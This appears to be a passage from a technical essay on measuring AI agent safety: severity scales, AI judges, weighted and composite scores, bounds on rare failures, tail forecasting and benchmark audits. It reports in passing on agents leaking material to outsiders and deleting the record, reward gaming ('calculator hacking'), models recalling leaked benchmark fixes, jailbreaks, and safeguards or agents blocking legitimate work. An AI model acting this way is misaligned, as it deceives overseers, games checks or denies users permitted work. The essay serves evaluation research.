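These results are compatible with spotlighting having no effect. The difference between one severe episode and three is too small to establish a rise. If spotlighting had no effect on severe outcomes, each of the four severe episodes would be equally likely to occur with or without it, and a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur about 62% of the time. The fall from 24 successes to 20 is also weak evidence of an improvement. It is only 0.8 standard errors, and half the episodes in each group reuse a single attack, so they are not fully independent.

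### How far AI judges can do the grading

Many evaluators have no program that can read severity from a log, so they would have to rely on AI judges. Owiredu-Ashley gave three such judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) plain descriptions of 188 episodes, half of which were harmful. Agreement between their severity ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The measure counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

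The sample was easy to grade, though, because 94 of its 188 episodes were at L0 and 79 at L4, with none at L1 or L2 and only one at L5. A judge that gave only L0 or L4, and always chose the closer of the two, would match the program exactly on 173 episodes, or 92%. Two of the three real judges did worse, at 86% and 90%, and the third reached 97%. The high agreement shows that the judges can tell harmless episodes from harmful ones, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell neighbouring levels apart.

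All three judges also graded every L6 episode as L4. Owiredu-Ashley takes this as a failure to recognise escalation, but the scale may partly explain it. L6 requires actions of increasing severity, and the paper's example is an agent that sends material to an outsider and then deletes the record of sending it. The paper's table of tools grades the first action L4 and the second L3. Severity therefore falls from one action to the next, and L4 looks like a reasonable grade for the whole episode. If the judges are right about these episodes, the number of worst cases rose from zero to one under spotlighting.

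The judges' mistakes were mostly overestimates of severity, which are safer than underestimates. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models misjudge the severity of software flaws in bug reports, counts overestimates and underestimates separately and records how often a grade is off by one or two levels. Evaluators of agents should do the same, because an overall agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge is underrating the most serious failures.

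### Weighted loss

Sometimes a single number is unavoidable, for instance when a developer has to rank dozens of versions of an agent. The usual choice is the weighted loss. Each level of severity s gets a weight w(s), with 0 for a safe outcome, and the loss is the average weight over n cases:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i) = P(\text{failure}) \times E[w \mid \text{failure}]$$

The second form splits the loss into how often the agent fails and how bad its failures are on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low-, medium- and high-severity violations. If an agent commits several violations in one task, only the worst counts. The safety score is one minus the loss.

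With these weights, agent A's four low-severity failures add up to 1.0, while agent B's two low and two high ones add up to 2.5. Over 200 cases, that gives safety scores of 99.5% and 98.75%. The scores are in the right order but crowded near 100% again. Reporting the loss itself is clearer, because B's is two and a half times as large as A's.

Average severity can be misleading on its own because it covers only failures, so fixing mild ones raises it. B's failures have an average weight of 0.625. If its developer fixed the two minor mistakes, the average would rise to 1, the worst possible value, even though the agent would be safer. The total loss would correctly fall, from 2.5 to 2.0.

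Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, using an AI judge to grade violations. In a customer-service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and the newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the researchers still left safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% could still have a good average score. They treat any deterioration in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

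The choice of weights can decide a ranking. Suppose agent C has ten minor failures and agent D has one grave failure. If both kinds of failure count the same, C's loss is ten times D's. If a grave failure counts ten times as much as a minor one, the two agents tie, and if it counts more than that, D is worse.

Published weights give different answers for C and D. Rabanser and colleagues' ratio of 4 to 1 makes C clearly worse, by 2.5 to 1.0. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that check medical reasoning, assigns 0.1 to minor steps and 1.0 to critical ones, and that ratio would produce an exact tie. Neither ratio comes from measured harm. The medical benchmark says explicitly that its severity levels describe how it built the test cases and are not physicians' ratings of clinical harm. Evaluators have a better basis for weights when failures have a measurable cost, such as money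 lost or hours of repair. (Weights based on how well an item separates models serve a different purpose and carry no information about harm.)

### Levels are not quantities

Averaging the level numbers is also a choice of weights, because it counts an L4 failure as twice as bad as an L2 failure. L4 is worse than L2 on Owiredu-Ashley's scale, but the definitions don't establish how much worse. The scale is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers carries information.

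*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how models handle mental-health counselling, converts a severity level from 1 to 5 into a score with the formula (5 − severity)/4, so each additional level lowers the score by 0.25. But it also counts level 2 and above as a clinically significant failure. There is no reason to expect the step from acceptable behaviour to failure (level 1 to 2) to equal the step between two degrees of serious failure (level 4 to 5).

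Some comparisons hold under any sensible weights. Let N_k be the number of failures at level k or above, and let w_k be the weight of level k, with w_0 = 0. The total loss over all cases can then be written as

$$nL = \sum_{k\ge 1}(w_k - w_{k-1})\,N_k$$

As long as the weights never decrease from one level to the next, every term in brackets is zero or positive. So if, for every level, one agent has no more failures at or above that level than another, its loss can't be higher, whichever such weights are used. Agent A passes this test against agent B because it has the same number of failures in total and fewer grave ones. Neither C nor D passes the test against the other, because C has more failures in total and D has more grave ones, so to rank them someone has to decide how much worse a grave failure is.

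Spotlighting is another case where the weights matter:

| GPT-4o mini, main test | L3 or above | L4 or above | L5 or above | L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Spotlighting | 31 | 27 | 3 | 2 |

Spotlighting has six fewer episodes at L4 than no defence, but one more at L5 and one more at L6. Its loss is therefore higher if an L5 and an L6 together outweigh six L4s. If each level is r times as bad as the one below, this happens when r + r² > 6, so when r is greater than 2. If the level numbers themselves are the weights, spotlighting has the lower loss, with a total of 125 compared with 138 for no defence.

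To test a ranking more generally, an evaluator can choose a range of plausible weights, draw many sets from it at random, and recalculate the ranking for each. Suppose each level is between 1 and 10 times as bad as the one below, with a single ratio for all levels in each draw, sampled uniformly on a logarithmic scale. Spotlighting then has the lower loss in 30% of the draws. That figure depends on the chosen range, so it is not the probability that the defence is better. The tipping point of 2 is more useful, since readers can compare it with their own view of how much worse each level is. The evaluator should also resample the episodes in each draw. Otherwise the result will reflect uncertainty about the weights but not the chance variation in counts as small as one and three.

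A simpler check is to move the cut-off for what counts as harmful. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which studies how agents decide whether to use tools, counts scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale as harmful and recalculates the harm rate with a cut-off of 4. If two agents swap ranks when the cut-off moves, their ranking depends on how the evaluator weights mild failures relative to serious ones.

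### When average severity and failure rate disagree

Average severity can rise without the failures becoming graver. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, one of the two benchmarks in the survey that weight by severity. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a target that it won't meet through honest work, such as a recruitment quota for a clinical trial that has too few eligible patients. Up to four AI judges score each run from 0 to 5, and the run gets their median score. The misalignment rate is the share of runs that score 3 or more.

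Llama-4-Maverick had the second-lowest misalignment rate of 12 models, at 16.2%, but the third-highest average severity, at 1.68. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate, 21.2%, but a lower average severity, 0.71. Llama-4-Maverick therefore appears to fail less often than GPT-5.5 but much more seriously.

Much of Llama's high average comes from runs that scored below 3, where the scale places self-corrected and negligent behaviour. Llama scored 3 or more in 12 of its 74 runs. Even if all 12 had received the maximum of 5, they would account for only 60 of its roughly 124 severity points, so the other 62 runs must have averaged at least 1. GPT-5.5 had 17 runs at 3 or more, which account for at least 51 of its roughly 57 points, so its remaining runs scored almost zero. The averages can't show whether Llama's worst runs were more severe than GPT-5.5's, but a count of runs at each level would.

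The scale also mixes intention with consequence. The judges reserve scores of 3 to 5 for intentional violations, so an agent that carelessly destroys a database could score lower than one that deliberately fudges a minor statistic. That may suit a benchmark about misalignment, but measuring how much damage an agent is likely to do requires a different scale.

### Harm scores that measure completion

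Some "harm scores" measure how completely an agent carried out a harmful task, not how severe the harm would be. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 110 explicitly malicious tasks, expanded to 440 with variants, in categories from copyright infringement to terrorism. Each task has a list of checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, and a run earns partial credit for passing some of them. A completed copyright violation can therefore score 100%, about twice as much as a half-completed terrorism task.

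Partial credit doesn't necessarily correspond to partial harm. One task in the benchmark has four checks, covering the tools, their order, and a message's recipient and content. An agent that gets only the recipient wrong passes three of the four, although the message would never reach the intended person.

Andriushchenko and colleagues had a good reason for scoring completion. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave the model too confused to do anything dangerous, but would still count as successes if only refusals were measured. The harm score is roughly the share of tasks the model doesn't refuse, multiplied by its average score on those tasks. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 16.7% of the tasks and scored 81.9% on the rest, which gives 68%, close to its reported harm score of 68.7%. It scored 82% on harmless versions of the tasks, so the second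 factor mostly measures competence, and a more capable model that refuses equally often will get a higher harm score.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which looks for unsafe behaviour in agents that operate computers, comes closer to grading consequences. It tells its judge to consider whether the damage is reversible and how far it spreads. But its scale from 0 to 100 assigns 50 to partly harmful behaviour and 100 to fully and unambiguously harmful behaviour, so the score mixes severity with completeness and strength of evidence. An agent that plainly carried out a trivial harm in full could score 100.

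### Composite safety scores

Composite scores add other qualities to safety, such as usefulness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, ran 12 models on a suite built from 496 tasks. An AI judge scored each run on outcome safety (whether the agent prevented the harm), security awareness (whether it recognised the attack) and task utility (whether it completed the legitimate work). For most types of task, the composite is

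$$S = 0.6 \times \text{outcome safety} + 0.2 \times \text{awareness} + 0.2 \times \text{utility}$$

When the user's own request is malicious, there is no legitimate work to score, so the weights become 0.7 for outcome safety and 0.3 for awareness. Tasks without an attacker use outcome safety alone.

In one set of 181 tasks with instructions hidden in outside content, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had unsafe outcomes in 7.2% of tasks and Qwen3.5-397B in 0.6%, or 13 tasks against one. DeepSeek nevertheless got the higher composite score, 87.0 against 83.3:

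| | Unsafe outcomes | Outcome safety | Awareness | Utility | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.2% | 93.1 | 62.2 | 93.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.6% | 99.5 | 25.9 | 92.7 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek's 36-point lead in awareness added 7.3 points to its composite score, while its 6.4-point deficit in outcome safety subtracted only 3.8. Moving a tenth of the total weight from awareness to outcome safety would put Qwen ahead.

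Rewarding awareness can be justified, since a model that avoids harm without noticing the attack may fall for a better attack. But that is a prediction about other attacks, and many readers will assume that the model with the higher safety score caused less harm. Across all of AgentCanary, the composite ranks the 12 models in the same order as the unsafe outcome rate, except that two adjacent models swap places. It therefore adds little to the overall ranking, and in this set of tasks it ranks the less safe model first.

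Usefulness can outweigh safety in the same way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested safeguards that check an agent's plans before it acts, and reported AgentHarm's harm score alongside a composite of helpfulness and safety. For the model Kimi-2.5, a safeguard called ToolSafe cut the harm score from 36.9 to 6.6, but the composite fell from 74.6 to 68.7, probably because ToolSafe blocked too much legitimate work. In a separate test with hidden instructions, it reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 58% to 10%. The researchers' own safeguard had the best composite, 82.8, but its harm score was 13.3, twice ToolSafe's. The better choice depends on how severe the remaining harms are, which neither score measures.

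*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which examines the software that connects a model to its tools, weights violations by severity. It measures them relative to the number of opportunities for a violation, which is fairer to agents that do more work and so have more chances to fail. It then combines the result with task completion, so a low score can mean that an agent is dangerous or that it is ineffective.

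Averaging over several benchmarks is also a problem because they may disagree about which models are safe. In the survey of 40 benchmarks, Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them and found almost no agreement between the rankings. Kendall's W was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

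I would not put much weight on that figure.

 

Ten of the 11 models with complete results had an attack success rate of zero on the benchmark InjecAgent, so its ranking barely separates them and could hardly agree with the other three. The AgentDojo results are also puzzling, because the survey reports an attack success rate of 100% for GPT-5.4, while Owiredu-Ashley recorded no successful attacks on the same model in 25 undefended episodes from one of AgentDojo's suites. The set-ups may have differed, or the survey may have reversed the scores, which would also explain why Grok came out safest. Averaging the four benchmarks would have hidden both problems.

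*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) sorts every answered run into three groups instead of computing a composite score. The groups are runs with a violation, runs that are clean and correct, and runs that are clean but don't achieve the goal. An agent that stays safe by declining work is easy to spot, because many of its runs fall into the last group. The benchmark lists unanswered runs separately and places models in the same tier when their violation rates are too close to tell apart. Splitting the violations by severity would add only a few columns and wouldn't require weights.

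## Measuring failures that have become rare

Severity grades can't help with a model that produced no failures, such as GPT-5.4 in its 25 undefended episodes in Owiredu-Ashley's test. Its observed failure rate was 0%, and the usual standard error formula also gives zero. Both would still be zero after 25 million episodes without a failure, so neither shows which failure rates the test has ruled out.

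### Zero failures and the rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes all n trials with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

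The approximation works because ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a model has no failures on 100 items, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, and on 400 items it is 0.75%. For GPT-5.4's 25 episodes, the exact bound is 11%. An evaluator needs 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

When a model shows no failures in n samples, the upper limit on its failure rate is a constant divided by n, and a higher confidence level requires a larger constant. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on school mathematics problems, drawing up to a million samples from about 100,000 variants of each problem. Where they saw no failures, they used a two-sided 99% interval and reported an upper limit of 5.3/n, which is 0.00053% for a million samples.

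A few failures raise the constant too:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n |

Claude Fable 5.1's five successful attacks in 7,124 runs therefore give an observed rate of 0.07% and an upper bound of 0.15%.

### The cost of comparing two small rates

Comparing two models takes far more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent trials needed for each model is

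$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this comes to about 47,000 trials per model, in which the models would fail about 47 and 24 times. Detecting a halving from 0.01% would take about 470,000 trials per model, because failures are ten times rarer. Larger differences take fewer trials, and separating 0.1% from 0.01% takes roughly 11,000 per model.

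A paired comparison, in which both models answer the same items, needs about 16,000 items in the best case, where the worse model fails every item that the better one fails.

On one of the mathematics problems, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models pass more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails about 2.4 times as often. Each answer was the majority vote of 16 attempts, so a single attempt would be less reliable. An ordinary benchmark of a few hundred items is too small to detect this difference.

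### Repeating the same items

Running each item many times gives more trials, but it only measures how consistent a model is on the items in the test. Estimating how often the model will meet an item it can't do requires new items. Suppose a model passes 100 items ten times each without a failure. If every run on every item had the same chance of failing, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But the model may always pass some kinds of item and always fail others. In that case, nearly 3% of new items could be ones it always fails, despite the 1,000 passes.

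Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an item on which the model succeeds with probability ρ,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \rho^k$$

A benchmark's score is an average over its tasks, so two agents can both score 90% but fail in different ways. One may succeed 90% of the time on every task, while the other always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest.

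| | Pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform agent | 90% | 99.999% | 90%⁵ = 59% |
| Split agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a program can check the results and keep a good one, the uniform agent is better, because a retry nearly always succeeds. The split agent is preferable when every attempt reaches a customer, especially if its owner can recognise the tasks it fails and send them elsewhere. Evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each item before averaging, because raising the average pass rate to the fifth power would give 59% for both agents.

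They also shouldn't simply raise each item's observed rate to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this overestimates pass^k on average. With C successes in N runs, the unbiased estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

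For nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, the first formula gives 126/252, or 50%, because half of all sets of five runs include the one failure. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59%.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on a model's pass rate as well as its consistency. For k = 3, the gap on an item with pass rate ρ is 3ρ(1−ρ), which shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 0% or 100%. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 models three times on 58 ride-hailing tasks and found the largest gaps, of 33 to 39 points, among the mid-ranked models. The formula predicts this pattern even if the best models are no more consistent than their pass rates imply. Near saturation, both the gap and the pass rate differ little between models.

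### Estimating the spread across tasks

The framework of Milletarì and Kundu separates noise between runs from differences between tasks. Each task i has its own success probability ρᵢ, and these probabilities vary across tasks with variance τ². With M tasks and N runs of each, the average pass rate has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. For a fixed total number of runs, MN, the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides them, so new tasks are a better use of the budget than repeats if the aim is to predict performance on other tasks. (If only the tasks in the benchmark matter, the first term drops out.)

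Observed pass rates differ between tasks partly by luck, so their variance s² overstates τ². An unbiased correction subtracts the expected noise:

$$\hat\tau^2 = s^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N-1}$$

Ten runs on each of ten tasks might look like this for the two agents:

| | Successes out of ten, by task | Estimated spread τ | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform agent | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 | 0.05 | 3.3 points |
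| Split agent | 10 on nine tasks, 0 on one | 0.32 | 10 points |

The standard error here is s/√M, which includes both sources of variation. Treating the 100 runs as independent would give a standard error of 3 points for both agents, which is about right for the uniform agent but less than a third of the true figure for the split one. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got 7.3 points with the correct method and 2.5 points by pooling the runs.

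They also applied the framework to a version of Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, on 507 business tasks. Training raised the average pass rate in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 points. Pass^k also rose, but pass@20 barely changed. Training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

Estimates of spread are unreliable when failures are rare. If the split agent were tested on ten randomly chosen tasks, it would have a 35% chance of getting only tasks it can do. It would then score 100%, with an estimated spread and standard error of zero. The rule of three, applied to the ten tasks rather than the 100 runs, gives a more realistic upper bound of 26%.

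Even two failures can hint at whether a model fails systematically on particular items. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 items ten times and fails twice in total. If every run were equally likely to fail, both failures would fall on the same item less than 1% of the time. Two failures on the same item are therefore fairly strong evidence that the model has a particular problem with that item.

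### Nines and longer runs

The gap between pass rates of 99% and 99.9% looks much wider as a count of failures. In a million tasks, a model at 99% fails about 10,000 times and a model at 99.9% fails about 1,000 times. If failures are independent, the first model has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without a failure, and the second has a 90% chance. Engineers call these rates "two nines" and "three nines".

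These conversions help show what a failure rate means in practice, but they add no evidence, because each is calculated from the same pass rate and inherits its uncertainty. On a 1,000-item benchmark, the first model would have failed ten times and the second once. The 95% interval for the chance of 100 successes in a row is 16% to 62% for the first model and 57% to 99.7% for the second. A model with no failures on 100 items has infinitely many nines and an estimated 100% chance of passing another 100 in a row, but the 95% lower bound on that chance is 5%.

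The conversion to longer runs also assumes that the model behaves like the uniform agent. An agent that always succeeds on 99% of tasks and never on the rest has a 99% chance of completing a randomly chosen task 100 times in a row, compared with 37% for the uniform agent. In a long task, the agent may also notice an early mistake and correct it.

Using a benchmark's failure rate to estimate failures in deployment also assumes that users' queries resemble those in the benchmark. Kim and colleagues point out that the 0.0559% violation rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking on internal safety benchmarks means over 500 failures per million queries. But developers often choose safety prompts because they are difficult, so the figure is a poor estimate for ordinary use.

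### Sampling where failures are likely

Evaluators need fewer trials if they know roughly which inputs cause failures. In the mathematics experiments, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used early failures to learn which values often caused trouble, tested those values more often, and then corrected for the oversampling. A failure on an input that they had made ten times as likely counted as a tenth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate.

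The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. Two other settings of the method gave about 84-fold for the same model and problem, and no other combination of model and problem gained more than about 17-fold. One reason is that some failures are scattered elsewhere, and the evaluator still has to find them by more or less ordinary sampling. On the juggling problem these made up 18% of failures, and the saving was only about fivefold.

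Importance sampling also works on a model's replies to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from brute-force sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

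A single run can miss many failures. In a brute-force test, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. But an AI judge graded the replies, and a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of requests at least once. When failures are this rare, the judge's errors can be as common as the failures.

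A third approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, then one prompt in 1,000 passes all three, but no stage requires estimating a proportion smaller than 10%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their method needs only the model's replies. However, it generates prompts by turning random numbers into sequences of tokens, and its probabilities apply only to prompts generated that way. The researchers warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

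### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

All of these methods still have to reach the rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead tried to predict them from near misses. A prompt that gets a safe reply today may have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one, and another prompt a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This "elicitation probability" is informative even when no harmful reply has occurred. The method has four steps:

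1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose the line puts the worst prompt in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%.

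Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the evaluation prompts include the kinds that will cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour.

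They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true probability, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

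Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful replies. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. That test excluded the rarest failures, since a few hundred samples per prompt can't measure a one-in-a-million chance.

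The forecast did less well in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the true worst case was higher than the forecast at some deployment sizes. At each model's least favourable deployment size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend by model size. This was a harsh test, because the forecasts used only 44 prompts and the figures describe each model's worst result. With 5,000 prompts and five other measures of the conversations, such as length and toxicity, the average forecast was too high for four of the measures.

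Schwarzer and Niekum also explain how the second assumption fails. In one experiment, especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 will probably contain some. If the sample contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully doesn't help.

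By the rule of three, a kind of prompt that is absent from 1,000 evaluation prompts could still make up 0.3% of traffic, or 3,000 prompts in a million. Near misses on other prompts may contain no information about how the model would respond to prompts of the missing kind.

Angell and colleagues used their more accurate probabilities in a forecast of the same general type and reported good predictions for unseen prompts. They randomly split 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests into an evaluation set and a deployment set. Their test was much easier because nearly every "unseen" prompt had a paraphrase in the evaluation set, and the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

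### Predictions checked against real use

A developer with enough real conversations can directly count failures that are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and used graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic.

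Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate that followed. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The study set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations with no cases would give an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate.

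Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A larger sample would not have prevented this, because at the real rate 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases, give or take six. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including how tools behaved. They estimated that with a perfect simulation their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

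## Repairing the test and building harder items

When the best models fail only a few per cent of a benchmark's items, many of those failures may come from faults in the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares the errors that models made on 14 benchmarks before and after faulty and ambiguous items were corrected. On eight of them, faults in the benchmark accounted for at least three quarters of the recorded errors, and on one, for 93%. Nearly every model still made mistakes on nearly every corrected benchmark, so the false errors had been obscuring real ones.

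Evaluators should audit a benchmark before replacing it. Wrong answer keys and overly strict tests lower scores by failing correct work. Loose tests raise scores by passing incomplete work, and leaked items raise them by letting models pass from memory. These errors can offset each other, so a badly flawed benchmark can still produce a reasonable-looking score.

Faults that reject correct work create a noise ceiling, the highest score a sound model could reach. If a fraction f of the items reject correct work, and a model still passes a share g of those through luck or memory, its ceiling is

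$$1 - f(1-g)$$

With 10% of items faulty and g at zero, a model that scores 89% has one point left to gain, not 11.

A reasonable audit has five steps:

1. Collect every item that the best models repeatedly fail, and a random sample of the items they pass.
2. Have at least two experts judge each item before they see any model's answer.
3. Sort the items into sound, repairable and broken, and record the reason.
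4. Repair or remove the faulty items and rescore every model.
5. Publish the old and new scores together with the estimated ceiling.

People tend to skip the sample of passed items, and without it an audit finds mainly the faults that lower scores.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged.

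| Result of the review | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other material faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another, the original code change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

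The 59.4% share of faulty tasks applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so the highest achievable score is about 84% if the other tasks are sound. The record at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so little room for improvement remained.

Models could also pass faulty tasks for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the record score had risen in six months. Overly strict tests favor models that remember a leaked fix, because those models know the details needed to pass.

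OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the results show that leaks exist but not how many points they add to a model's score.

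The audit didn't cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) suggests that those need checking too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of the software projects to review solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. A pass on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of useful work than it sounds, though the rejections don't show that half of the passes were wrong, since the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

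### SWE-Bench Pro and its 70% ceiling

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026.

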